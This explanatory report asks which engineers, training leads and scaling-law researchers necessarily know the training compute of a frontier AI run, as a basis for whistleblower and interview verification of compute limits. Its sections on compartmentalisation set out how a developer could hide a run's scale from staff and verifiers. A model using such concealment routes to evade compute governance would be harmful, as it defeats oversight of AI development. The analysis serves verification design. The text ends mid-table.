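# Which technical staff necessarily know the scale of a frontier AI training run

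## What the scale of a training run is and what it means to observe it

A training run is the computation that turns an untrained AI model into a working one. The model starts as a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, with random values. The developer's computers feed it data in batches, measure how badly it predicts each batch, and shift every parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. For a language model, the data is mostly text, split into tokens (word fragments or similar units). During the long first phase, called pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token. The developer decides beforehand roughly how many tokens the model will read, which is called its token budget. In shorter later phases, together called post-training, the model learns to follow instructions, use tools and so on.

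The largest runs use thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. When hardware fails, the run resumes from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model and the state of its training. All of this counts as one run, including the restarts, as long as it trains one model. Four quantities measure a run's scale: the number of chips, the number of tokens, the elapsed time, and the training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations. Engineers count these operations in FLOP (floating-point operations). One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication.

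Lawmakers have focused on regulating training compute, and some researchers propose that states check each other's compliance partly by talking to the people who work on training runs. Inspectors could learn from these conversations only what those people know. Hundreds of people contribute to a large model, and it is unclear how many of them could tell an inspector how big the run was. There seems to be no published survey of laboratory staff on this question, so the evidence has to come from what each job technically requires, the operations reports that developers publish, lists of contributors, and accounts by insiders.

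### Two ways to compute the size

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe two methods for companies that have to report their training compute. One starts from the model and its data. When a token passes through a model, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so this forward pass costs about 2 FLOP per parameter. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, costs about 4 more. Hence:

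training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Llama 3 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, makes a good worked example because Meta published nearly all the inputs. Newer models have overtaken it, but the arithmetic has not changed. According to Meta's Llama Team, in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the model has 405 billion parameters and read 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

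The team gives the same total. The formula also fits older models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-3 (175 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens) and 5.63 × 10²³ for DeepMind's Chinchilla (70 billion, 1.34 trillion), and the formula reproduces both to within half a per cent. The match is weak confirmation, because researchers often fill in such tables with the formula itself, but it does show how settled the convention is. Anyone in the field who learns the parameter and token counts can calculate the training compute.

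The other method starts with each chip's theoretical peak speed, which the manufacturer publishes. No real run reaches this peak, because chips spend much of their time moving data and waiting for one another. The share of the peak that goes into useful training arithmetic is called utilisation.

training compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Meta used up to 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips, eight to a server (a node, in the usual term), which makes 2,048 nodes. The Commission's worked examples take 989 trillion FLOP per second as the H100's peak. At 40 per cent utilisation the cluster performs

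16,384 × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 0.40 ≈ 6.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second

and at that pace 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 5.9 million seconds, or 68 days. That is an idealised figure and not the length of the run on a calendar. The Llama Team reports utilisation between 38 and 43 per cent depending on the stage, and one of its configurations used only 8,192 chips. It also puts effective training time, the share of elapsed time that the cluster spent on useful training, at something over 90 per cent. At exactly 90 per cent the 68 days become 75, and any stretch on half the chips adds more.

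Each formula can produce a different kind of error when someone knows only some of the inputs. Llama 3 is a dense model, in which every parameter works on every token. Many other models are mixtures of experts, which use only a fraction of their parameters on any one token. For these models, the parameter count in the formula should include only the parameters used on each token, called active parameters. Somebody who knows that a model has a trillion parameters, but not that only a twentieth of them are active, will overstate the compute twentyfold. *Training compute thresholds*, a study in a collection on the EU's AI Act, lists complex architectures among the difficulties of estimating compute.

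Utilisation is the weak input in the hardware-based estimate. The number format also matters, because an H100's peak throughput roughly doubles when it computes with 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers. Some developers also save memory by making the chips repeat part of the forward pass. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) reproduces an older rule of thumb for training time that has an 8 where the formula above has a 6, because it includes this repetition. The Commission does not count repeated work, so an estimate based on how busy the chips look could be a third too high.

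These errors are tolerable for many purposes. Someone who knows that a run used 16,384 H100s for about ten weeks in 16-bit arithmetic, and who guesses that utilisation was between 30 and 50 per cent, would estimate between 2.9 × 10²⁵ and 4.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That range is wide, but all of it is above a legal limit of 10²⁵, so the estimate is precise enough to show that the run exceeded the limit.

### The legal and proposed limits

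Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to carry systemic risk if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, and its provider takes on extra duties of testing, incident reporting and security. The Commission uses a lower figure, 10²³ FLOP, as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose. California's 2025 frontier AI statute, SB 53, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP.

A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that wants a halt to the development of superintelligence, sets much stricter thresholds. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and any post-training run above 10²³ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and the state concerned would have to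 hand over the code, the data and an estimate of the total FLOP before the run began. Scher and colleagues describe these thresholds as best guesses and, by their count, between 50 and 100 existing models were already above 10²⁴ FLOP in mid-2025.

The last column below shows how long the Llama 3 cluster would take to reach each line at the 6.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second worked out above.

| Source of the limit | Training compute (FLOP) | Consequence | Time to reach it |
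|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues, monitored runs | 10²² | Prior report and approval | 26 minutes |
| European Commission, indicative criterion | 10²³ | Model probably counts as general-purpose | 4 hours |
| Scher and colleagues, post-training | 10²³ | Ban | 4 hours |
| Scher and colleagues, all training | 10²⁴ | Ban | 43 hours |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Presumption of systemic risk | 18 days |
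| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Frontier-model duties | About 6 months |

How much a witness has to know depends on how far the run exceeds the limit. To recognise a breach of the draft treaty's ban, a witness would need to know only that a cluster of this size had spent a week training one model, not the token budget or the planned finish date. Against a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, the same witness would need to know fairly accurately how long the run lasted. Close calls are harder still. If a developer used 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and declared 0.9 × 10²⁵, only somebody who had seen the actual figure could expose the false declaration, because a calculation from chips and weeks would be too rough. Even specialists' round estimates depend heavily on their assumptions. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s would need around one week to perform 10²² FLOP. That is right if the chips run at their full 16-bit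 peak (or at half their 8-bit peak), but at Llama 3's utilisation in 16-bit it would take 18 days.

European law already requires AI providers to do this calculation. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing 10²⁵ FLOP, or of learning that it will. The Commission interprets this to mean that providers should estimate the total before the large pre-training run starts, because planning such a run involves allocating compute up front. If the estimate is below the threshold, the provider should keep tracking actual and expected compute use for the rest of the model's life. The notice must give the figure to two significant digits and explain the method. The provider can use either formula or another approach, as long as it judges the result accurate to within 30 per cent and records its assumptions.

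The Commission asks for cumulative compute, which can be more than any single team sees. The total includes fine-tuning and the compute used to generate private synthetic training data, even data the developer later discarded. It excludes evaluations, failed experiments and the training of auxiliary models. If pre-training takes 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and a later phase of reinforcement learning takes 3 × 10²⁴, the model's total of 1.1 × 10²⁵ exceeds the European threshold of 10²⁵, although neither team's own run does.

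So at least one person at a compliant company knows the total, though the guidelines put the duty on the company and name no job title. The guidelines are a limited source of witnesses because they are not binding and apply only to models for the EU market. The Commission's power to fine providers under these rules dates only from 2 August 2026. Most importantly, a developer or state that means to hide a run will not file a notice about it. In that case, the only people certain to know the scale are those who need to know it to do their jobs.

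### Why a verifier would want witnesses

Suppose two rival states agree to cap training compute. Each would submit declarations, formal statements of what its computing clusters are used for, and a verifier would have to check whether they were true. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a technical method that could do part of this, compute accounting, in which a data centre keeps a register of what its chips have done. The verifier checks the register, for instance by re-running samples of the work, until too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. But re-running requires a computing facility that both sides trust, and most of the technical methods the paper surveys still need years of development.

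Verification through personnel is available now. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND that has not had formal peer review, describes six largely independent layers of verification. Three depend on features of the chips or on devices attached to them, and three depend on personnel: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work. The personnel layers all rely on the difficulty of keeping a large group quiet. They are cheap and have long precedent, and they could also catch attempts to fool the technical layers, since people have to carry out those attempts.

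Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective for a wide range of claims, but Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness unclear because it depends on how many accomplices a violation needs and how loyal they are. A violator could restrict the work to a small group of well-vetted people under surveillance, and automation of AI research may reduce the number of people needed anyway. Neither paper calculates the minimum number for a run of a given size.

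Baker and colleagues count the names in the contributor lists of well-known models: 287 for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google DeepMind's Gemini. The developers define "contributor" differently, and the lists probably omit many people, such as data-centre staff and employees of suppliers. The lists are also weak evidence of who knew the scale. The Llama 3 project included experiments with images, video and speech as well as work on safety filters, none of which obviously requires knowing how many tokens the language model was trained on.

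Their breakdown of who would have information about which kind of violation is more useful here. It is based on a literature review, 18 expert interviews and their own analysis.

| Violation | Staff who would have information, according to Baker and colleagues |
|---|---|
| A false or non-compliant declaration about a known activity | Researchers and engineers on the declared activity; officials and managers who order or coordinate the violation; specialists who defeat the technical checks |
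| Undeclared use of a known cluster | Researchers and engineers on the hidden activity, or on a permitted one that serves as its cover; the same officials and specialists; staff who oversee or manage the cluster |
| An undeclared cluster | All the groups above except that cluster staff are those who design and set it up; data-centre builders, operators and guards; suppliers of chips, energy and equipment; finance, procurement and legal staff |

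The list of people who would know grows as the violation becomes more physical. Hiding a building full of chips involves electricians, accountants and guards, whereas a false statement about a known run may involve only those close to it. For questions of scale, though, the categories are coarse. "Researchers and engineers" comes first in every row and covers most of the names on a contributor list. An engineer might notice that a declaration misstates where a model came from without knowing whether its compute figure is right. Cluster managers are missing from the first row, though they could contradict a declaration that gave half the true number of chips. Baker and colleagues present these as some of the employees who would know, so the gaps are not errors. But a programme designer has to go through the jobs one by one, whether the aim is to find whistleblowers or to have employees check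 declarations against what they know.

### The test for unavoidable observation

The first question about each job is what information a person must see to do it. Direct observation means that a measure of scale appears in a file, dashboard or log that the job requires. Derivation means that the person can calculate scale from other quantities the job requires, in which case the likely error also matters.

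People see much of what they see at work only out of habit or convenience, and an employer with something to hide can practise compartmentalisation, dividing work and access so that each person sees only what their own task needs. For example, it can show training progress as a percentage instead of a token count and give the project a code name. A person necessarily knows the scale of a run only if their job could not be done without that number, or could be done only with more disruption than the developer would tolerate. Anyone else who knows the scale may well be a witness today, but a verifier should not count on them in a programme designed to catch deliberate concealment.

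An electrician in the hall that houses the cluster has to know the cluster's size, measured as an electrical load, because their job is to supply that load. Meta's H100s had a power rating of 700 watts each, so 16,384 of them draw up to 11.5 megawatts, before counting CPUs, network switches and cooling. If the electrician also knows the type of chip, they can work out how many there are, perhaps to within a few tens of per cent once they allow for the other equipment. They may or may not know the size of the run, because their job doesn't require them to know whether the chips are working on one model or fifty, or how many operations they have performed.

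It also matters whether a person knows the planned total or the actual one. The planned total exists before the run begins, and an agreement that requires approval in advance needs witnesses who know it. It can often be estimated from the run's settings. Llama 3's learning-rate schedule, the plan for making smaller adjustments to the parameters as training proceeds, covered 1.2 million steps, and for most of the run each step read 16 million tokens. Multiplying the two gives 19.2 trillion tokens, 23 per cent above the actual total. Someone who also knew that the batch read at each step was half that size for the first 2.87 trillion tokens would get 16.3 trillion, which is within 5 per cent.

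The total so far grows daily and shows whether a run has already crossed a limit. The current rate is how fast the machines are working at a given moment. A high rate alone is little evidence of a large run, since a cluster may run at full speed for only an afternoon. The rate and a start date together give the total so far, and the rate and the token budget give the finishing date. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* quotes the second calculation, which Meta's researchers made for the original LLaMA in 2023: at 380 tokens per second on each of 2,048 chips, training on 1.4 trillion tokens takes about 21 days. Anyone who works with the rate for more than a few weeks can therefore calculate a lower bound on the total. Plans can change midway, so a person who saw only the original plan may be wrong about the outcome.

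A person can also know the scale of a training run without knowing its purpose. Someone could truthfully swear that a run used 16,384 chips for ten weeks and still not know what kind of model it produced. The European Commission gives hypothetical examples of models that each took 10²⁴ FLOP to train. One learned from a broad range of text and is probably a general-purpose model under the Act, while others that play chess, transcribe speech or model the weather are not. The draft treaty would likewise allow exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

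## Training leads and the engineers who launch and watch the run

Every training run starts from a configuration, a file or script that specifies the model, how it is divided across the chips, how much text each step processes and when to stop. Training leads, the senior researchers and engineers responsible for the run, decide what goes into the configuration. Other engineers turn those decisions into a job the cluster can run, restart it when it fails and watch its progress, sometimes on a rota. Anyone who reads the complete configuration can work out the planned training compute to within a few per cent, but it is less clear how many of these people have to read all of it.

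### The launch configuration

The parameter count follows from the model's shape. Llama 3 405B has 126 layers, and each layer represents a token as a list of 16,384 numbers. A layer consists mainly of attention matrices, which relate the tokens of a text to one another, and feed-forward matrices, which process each token separately. With the dimensions in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, the attention matrices come to 0.57 billion parameters per layer and the feed-forward matrices to 2.62 billion. The tables that convert tokens into numbers and back add about 4.2 billion more:

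126 × (0.57 + 2.62) billion + 4.2 billion ≈ 406 billion

An engineer who knows a model's shape can therefore work out its size without being told. The shape is also a more reliable guide to size than the model's name. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026), a study of multilingual training, includes a model labelled Llama-3 7B whose dimensions give only about 6.3 billion parameters.

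The chip count follows from the way the engineers divide the work. At two bytes per parameter, Llama 3's parameters alone take up 810 gigabytes, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. Meta therefore divided the work in four ways at once. Tensor parallelism splits individual matrices between chips, pipeline parallelism gives different layers to different chips, and context parallelism cuts up long texts. Data parallelism runs several copies of this whole arrangement, each on different text. Every chip has one position in each of the four divisions, so the product of the four numbers is the number of chips. Meta reported three layouts (a sequence is a stretch of text that the model processes as one unit):

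| Tensor | Context | Pipeline | Data | Chips (product) | Tokens per sequence | Sequences per data-parallel copy | Tokens per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 16 | 64 | 8,192 | 8,192 | 32 | 16.8 million |
| 8 | 1 | 16 | 128 | 16,384 | 8,192 | 16 | 16.8 million |
| 8 | 16 | 16 | 8 | 16,384 | 131,072 | 16 | 16.8 million |

Engineers who set up the layout need these numbers. A poor choice overflows the chips' memory or leaves chips idle while they wait for one another, and Meta built tools to project memory use and speed for different layouts. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) describes similar work on Apertus, an open model with 70 billion parameters that Swiss researchers trained on up to 4,096 chips in 2025. The team kept the tensor number at 4 to match the four chips in each server, and changed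 the pipeline and data numbers from phase to phase, partly to suit however much of the supercomputer was free. A developer could hide the model's purpose from these engineers, but not its shape or the number of chips.

The layout doesn't reveal how long the run will last. That depends on the number of steps, which usually sits close by in the same file. AMD's *TorchTitan backend configuration reference*, which documents an open-source training framework, lists a field for the total number of steps directly after the one for sequence length. For the multilingual model, the published settings are 133,600 steps of 512 sequences, each 2,048 tokens long:

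133,600 × 512 × 2,048 ≈ 140 billion tokens

With 6.3 billion parameters, that makes 5.3 × 10²¹ FLOP. Teams also calculate the number of steps from a token budget. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) used a budget of 60 billion tokens and batches of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, which gives 28,610 steps. Whoever enters the number of steps either already knows the token budget or can calculate it by multiplying the steps by the tokens per batch.

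The same multilingual study shows why this method is better than counting chip-hours. It lists 12,000 to 15,000 chip-hours for the 7B model, on 128 H100s. Someone who knew only that figure and assumed 40 per cent utilisation would estimate 1.7 to 2.1 × 10²² FLOP. That is three to four times too high, and would wrongly put the run above the draft treaty's 10²² FLOP threshold for monitored runs. If the hours cover only that run, actual utilisation was just 10 to 12 per cent. Large developers have strong reasons to do better, but a witness who estimates compute from chip-hours needs to know what utilisation the developer achieved.

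The configuration is also copied to logs and tracking services. According to *Understand logs and metrics*, a guide to the MaxText training framework, which runs on Google's chips, a run's log begins with its configuration so that engineers looking for a fault know exactly which settings were in force. NVIDIA's *Logging and Monitoring*, a guide to its Megatron Bridge framework, describes a setting that sends the full configuration to an experiment-tracking service at the start of the run. On a project that follows ordinary practice, anyone with access to the log or the tracking page can read the step count.

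A developer that wanted secrecy could keep the step count in a file that the launch engineer cannot open, since the launch script only has to pass the number to the software. The engineer could still tune the layout and start the job. The engineer therefore has to know some inputs to the compute estimate (the parameter count, the chips and the tokens per step), but only whoever sets the length of the run has to know the total.

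### What the engineers on watch see

During a run, the software prints a line of figures at regular intervals. In NVIDIA's framework, the standard line includes step counters, the number of samples processed, the time per step, the learning rate, the batch size and the average loss, which measures how badly the model predicts its data.

A developer who posts as stas00, in *[new feature] train finishing ETA!*, published four such lines from a run in January 2022. In the first, the run has reached iteration 104,000 of 391,390, has 12.3 days to go, and has consumed 48,168,384 samples, or 98.6 billion tokens. Each iteration uses 512 samples and takes 3.69 seconds. Dividing tokens by samples gives 2,048 tokens per sample, so the remaining 287,390 iterations will process another 301 billion tokens, for a planned total of 400 billion. Multiplying the total number of iterations by the current batch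 gives 410 billion, which is slightly too high, presumably because the early batches were smaller.

The software did not yet print an estimated finishing time, and stas00 wrote the post after calculating it often enough to want the feature built in. This is one engineer's remark about a run that was modest even then, but it shows that somebody routinely derived the length of a run from the log for work. Later frameworks do the calculation themselves. NVIDIA offers an estimate of the time remaining, and AMD's *Logging and experiment tracking* lists a similar option. NVIDIA also offers a progress file that records the number of chips and, at every checkpoint, the tokens processed and the total floating-point operations so far, so an engineer who can open it does not need to derive those figures. All of these features are optional, though, and a secretive developer would leave them off.

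A line like those in stas00's post doesn't contain the parameter count or the number of chips, so it isn't enough by itself to estimate compute. An engineer who has worked on the system for any length of time will probably know at least one of these.

The Apertus project shows how much information about a training run can reach people who did not design it. The scientific teams wrote the training recipe, and the staff of the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre kept the machine working. Coles and colleagues report that screens around the offices showed training progress against the project's deadlines. They also report that the tuned system processed about 723 tokens per second per chip and that training the largest model took over 6 million chip-hours. If that speed had held throughout, the model would have trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, using 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, around two thirds of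 the EU threshold. A developer with something to hide would take down the office screens first, but the centre's engineers needed to see the speed because they spent months finding out why it fluctuated.

Accounts from inside the largest developers are much rarer. In April 2025 OpenAI released a recorded conversation about training GPT-4.5, in which team members said that after launching the run they spent their days largely watching loss curves, which plot the model's prediction error as training proceeds. They often saw something that looked bad, and about half the time it turned out to be nothing. According to Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a set of machine-made notes on the conversation, they also compared interpreting noisy signals to reading tea leaves.

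The team had a status tracker that estimated when the run would finish. The run was slow at first, but as the engineers fixed problems, the estimate fell from about two years (the speaker made clear that this was a loose figure) to something tangible. The speaker mentioned this while describing how everybody's mood lifted, so presumably more than one or two leads could see the tracker. But the story doesn't show that everyone who could see it needed to, or that it displayed tokens or compute.

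An estimated finishing time can also mislead. It is the remaining work divided by the current speed, and on GPT-4.5 it started high because the speed was low. Suppose a run will take four months at 40 per cent utilisation, but in its first days the tracker shows two years. An engineer who multiplied two years by the size of the cluster and by 40 per cent would overestimate the training compute sixfold. (An engineer who knew about only one of the several clusters OpenAI used for GPT-4.5 would underestimate it.) A reading from late in the run, when the speed has settled, is much better evidence.

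### Whether anyone has to fix the total in advance

A tracker can only show a finishing time if somebody has entered a total. Whether the total has to be real depends largely on the learning-rate schedule. The learning rate (the size of each adjustment) normally rises during a short warm-up and later declines. In a cosine schedule the decline follows half a cosine wave:

rate at step t = minimum + ½ × (peak − minimum) × (1 + cos(π × t ÷ T))

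Here T is the step at which the learning rate stops declining, normally the end of the run. The software cannot calculate the learning rate for the first step of the decline without T, so somebody has to enter it before the launch. Meta entered 1.2 million steps for Llama 3.

If a developer entered a false T, such as twice the true number of steps, to mislead its own engineers, it would get a worse model. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) reports that a cosine schedule longer or shorter than the run produces a worse model than one that ends exactly when the run does. This agrees with an earlier result from DeepMind.

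The learning rate can reveal the total number of steps even if the developer hides it. Ignoring the warm-up, a schedule of 1.2 million steps has completed about 15 per cent of its decline at step 300,000. An engineer who saw that rate, and knew the peak, the minimum and the current step, could solve the formula for T and get 1.2 million. Removing the second number from "104,000 of 391,390" would therefore do little to hide the total if the log still printed the learning rate. But the learning rate is the same in all four lines that stas00 posted, so nobody could have used it to work out when that run would end.

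With a warmup-stable-decay schedule, developers don't need to set the total number of training steps in advance. The learning rate rises, stays constant for most of the run and declines only in a final stretch, and the leads can decide late when that stretch should begin. Until then, the maximum step count in the configuration can be any large number. Someone watching the run during the constant phase knows how much training has been completed, but may have no idea whether it will stop next week or in three months. They could still testify that a run had crossed a limit. They would be little help under an agreement that requires approval in advance, because the planned total might be known only to the leads or recorded only in a planning document. Using this schedule would not be suspicious, because a developer can choose it for ordinary technical reasons.

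### Reinforcement learning

The token counter is the best guide to compute in pre-training, but it works less well for reinforcement learning, which now takes up a larger part of training. The model generates attempts at a task, such as a proof or a piece of code, and a program or another model scores them. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely. Generating each token requires a forward pass, at about 2 FLOP per parameter, and training on a token takes the usual 6. The pre-training formula omits the compute used for generation.

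In a hypothetical run, a model with 70 billion parameters trains on 200 billion tokens of its own attempts. By the usual formula, the training takes 8.4 × 10²² FLOP. Generating the tokens adds 2.8 × 10²², for a total of 1.12 × 10²³. That is just over the draft treaty's 10²³ limit for post-training runs, so the run would be illegal if the limit counts generation, but an engineer who saw only the training side would honestly report that it was legal. The gap grows when the developer discards some attempts. If only a quarter of the generated tokens are used for training, generation alone takes 1.12 × 10²³ FLOP and the total rises to nearly 2 × 10²³. Scoring the attempts with another model would add more. Training on the same attempts several times would increase training's share of the total.

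Errors of this kind used to be negligible. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that until recently most language models used about 100 times more compute in pre-training than in post-training, so an error might miss only a quarter of 1 per cent of the total. But new techniques for training reasoning models appeared around September 2024, and developers began to expand post-training quickly. Epoch AI cites one estimate that post-training compute can grow tenfold every four months. If it started at a hundredth of pre-training compute, it would match it after two such increases. Epoch AI did not expect that pace to last much more than a year, and all of these figures are estimates from outside the companies. Even so, a witness who knows only about pre-training is less useful now than in 2023.

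Counting chips and hours gives only a rough estimate of the compute used. A model generates text one token at a time, and the chips spend much of that time fetching parameters from memory, so utilisation is usually lower than in pre-training. Assuming 40 per cent utilisation for the whole phase would therefore probably give too high a figure. Counting only the trained tokens gives too low a figure, so the true one probably lies between the two.

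The engineer who launches the reinforcement-learning job knows the most about its scale. Coles and colleagues explain that this kind of training requires several instances of the model to run in parallel, which complicates memory use and communication, and that scaling it to thousands of chips took careful tuning of batch sizes and of how the model was split. An engineer could hardly do that tuning without knowing how many chips were used for training and how many for generation. Someone who maintains only the training side sees the trained tokens, while the people who run the generating side see the generated tokens. If the developer puts generation on separate machines, however, that work may look to them much like serving a model to customers.

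Neither group would necessarily know how much pre-training came before. Only someone who follows the model through all its phases, normally a lead, sees the cumulative total.

### Deciding the total and reading it

A training lead knows the planned scale because choosing it is part of the job. Meta's team started from a compute budget for Llama 3 and picked a model of 405 billion parameters to suit it. According to Deciphr AI's notes, people on OpenAI's GPT-4.5 project recalled that they knew a big new cluster was coming when they began, and that preparation started about a year before the run. The machine-learning and systems teams were working closely together on the design six to nine months before the launch, so leads on both teams must have had at least a rough idea of the scale before there was a run for engineers to watch. Leads also decide whether to extend a run, stop it early or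 move it to more chips, so they know about changes that would make the original configuration misleading. A developer can limit how many people make these decisions, but it can't hide the total from them by dividing up access.

The engineer on a watch rota has to judge whether the run is healthy, which requires the loss, the speed, the learning rate and some indication of how far the run has progressed. Engineers often want the finishing time and the token budget too, but do not strictly need them. A developer could replace both with a percentage, though this would cause some irritation and slow diagnosis. This engineer can therefore be relied on to know the total so far, but not the plan.

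For some limits, the total compute used so far is enough to show that a run has passed them. A cluster like Meta's passes the scale the draft treaty bans within two days, so an engineer who knew roughly how many chips the job was using would be able to tell after one weekend on duty. Under higher limits, an engineer who is on duty one week in six sees only part of the run directly, but they can work out how much training happened while they were away by comparing the step counter at the end of one shift with its value at the start of the next.

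## Scaling-law researchers

A training lead with a compute budget has to decide whether to train a large model on little text or a smaller one on a lot, and no developer can afford to try both at full size. To answer this question, scaling-law researchers train a series of small models, fit a curve (the scaling law) that relates the models' error to their compute, size or data, and extend the curve to the planned run. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) divides the work into four stages: designing a recipe for models of different sizes, training them, measuring their error and fitting the curve. Strictly speaking, none of these stages requires the size of the planned run, which is needed only afterwards, when somebody uses the curve.

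### How Meta sized Llama 3

Meta's team trained small models at a series of compute levels between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²² FLOP. It tried several model sizes at each level, ranging from 40 million to 16 billion parameters across the whole series. With compute fixed, a bigger model must train on less text. At 10²² FLOP, a model with 16 billion parameters can train on about 104 billion tokens, and one with 4 billion can train on about 417 billion. Loss is higher at both extremes of size, because the smallest models lack the capacity to learn all they could from the text and the largest train on too little of it, so loss plotted against size forms a U shape. The team fitted a parabola to each U and took its lowest point as the best model size at that compute level.

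It then fitted a law through those lowest points:

best number of tokens = A × C^α

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives A as 0.29 and α as 0.53. The team set C, the training compute, to its target of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 3,800 times the compute of its largest experiments, and the law recommended a model with 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion training tokens. The U-shaped curves also became flatter as compute increased, so a small departure from the recommendation would barely affect performance, and Meta settled on 405 billion parameters.

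Repeating the calculation with the printed numbers gives only 10.5 trillion tokens. An exponent of 0.538 instead of 0.53 removes the difference, so the paper presumably dropped the last digit. Someone who used the printed law to infer the compute budget from 16.55 trillion tokens would get 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than twice the true figure.

Meta also used the target to forecast test scores. The team first related training compute to the probability that a model assigns to the correct answer, using only the small models. It then related that probability to the share of questions answered correctly, adding the older and larger Llama 2 models. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the forecast was slightly below the finished model's score.

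### The GPT-4 forecasts

OpenAI had made forecasts of this kind for GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the formula:

L(C) = aC^b + c

L is the final loss and C is the training compute. The constant c is the loss that would remain however much compute the developer used, and b is a negative number that sets how quickly the rest of the loss shrinks as compute grows. OpenAI fitted the curve to models trained with at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training run began, OpenAI used the curve to predict the model's final loss on OpenAI's own code, which it had kept out of the training data. It made the prediction without looking at partial results, and the actual loss was very close to the curve.

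The company also forecast results on HumanEval, a test in which a model writes short Python functions. Researchers used small models trained with up to 1/1,000 of GPT-4's compute and fitted the average of −log(pass rate), which fell roughly as a power of compute. They left out the 15 hardest problems, sorted the others into six groups by difficulty, and registered their predictions before training finished. The predictions held up well except in the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than expected.

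OpenAI did not publish GPT-4's training compute, and its charts show compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's. Outside readers can't get the figure from these charts, but a researcher who trained the small models could, because that person chose the models' sizes and token counts and so knows their compute. For example, if a small run used 10²¹ FLOP and appears at 1/10,000 on the chart, GPT-4 would have used 10²⁵ FLOP.

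### What a developer could keep from the researcher

A scaling-law researcher does not have to know the exact total to fit a curve. A developer could ask the researcher for the fitted formula and have a training lead enter the target. With a law like Meta's, that step is one line of arithmetic, and splitting the work this way would not make the model worse.

It is harder for researchers to do without a rough idea of the total. They use these curves to choose between training recipes as well as model sizes, and the curves can cross. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* that methods which look better with little compute can be worse with a lot. If one recipe works better below 10²⁴ FLOP and another above it, a researcher can't recommend either without knowing which side the planned run is on. They could pass both curves to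 a lead each time, which would be slower, or guess from common practice. Meta extrapolated by a factor of 3,800 and OpenAI by about 10,000, so a researcher whose largest experiment used 10²² FLOP might expect a run between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. That is only a guess about the order of magnitude, because it is based on two projects.

The developer would also have to withhold the formula's outputs. A researcher who fitted the law for the optimal number of tokens can solve for the compute, C, after hearing that the plan is 16.55 trillion tokens. Any error in the law cancels out because the lead used the same law to set the token budget. Anyone who has the loss curve can likewise work out the compute from a predicted loss, even if the real model's loss later differs from the prediction.

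Someone then has to check the prediction against the real run. OpenAI compared its forecasts with the finished run to gain confidence that training had gone properly, which requires knowing both the run's loss and its compute. A lead could do this alone. But if the loss is higher than predicted, the developer needs to find out whether the curve or the run is at fault, and the obvious person to ask is whoever fitted the curve. That person would have to see the real run's loss at known amounts of compute. A researcher who validates forecasts therefore knows the scale, but one who only fits curves may not. A secretive developer would assign validation to people who already know the total.

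Scaling-law researchers often also help run the training itself. OpenAI's contributor list for GPT-4 names two co-leads for capability prediction, and one of them is also among the 24 people credited with "babysitting" the pre-training run. Counting the people who know the run's scale by function would therefore count that person twice.

### Working back from the final loss

Suppose the developer hides the compute and the forecast but lets the researcher see the final loss. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, published a curve that can serve as an illustration. They reconstructed 240 results from a chart in DeepMind's paper on its Chinchilla model and fitted

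loss = 1.8172 + 482.01 ÷ N^0.3478 + 2085.43 ÷ D^0.3658

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. If the developer always splits its compute between the two in the best way, the formula reduces to roughly

loss = 1.817 + 0.488 ÷ (C ÷ 10²¹)^0.178

This gives a loss of 2.305 at 10²¹ FLOP and 1.912 at 10²⁵. Turned round, it becomes

C = 10²¹ × (0.488 ÷ (loss − 1.817))^5.6

The power of 5.6 (1 divided by 0.178) is what makes the estimate fragile. Here is what happens to a researcher who sees a final loss of 1.912:

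| What the researcher has wrong | Estimated training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10²⁵ |
| The loss, by 0.01 either way | 5.6 × 10²⁴ to 1.8 × 10²⁵ |
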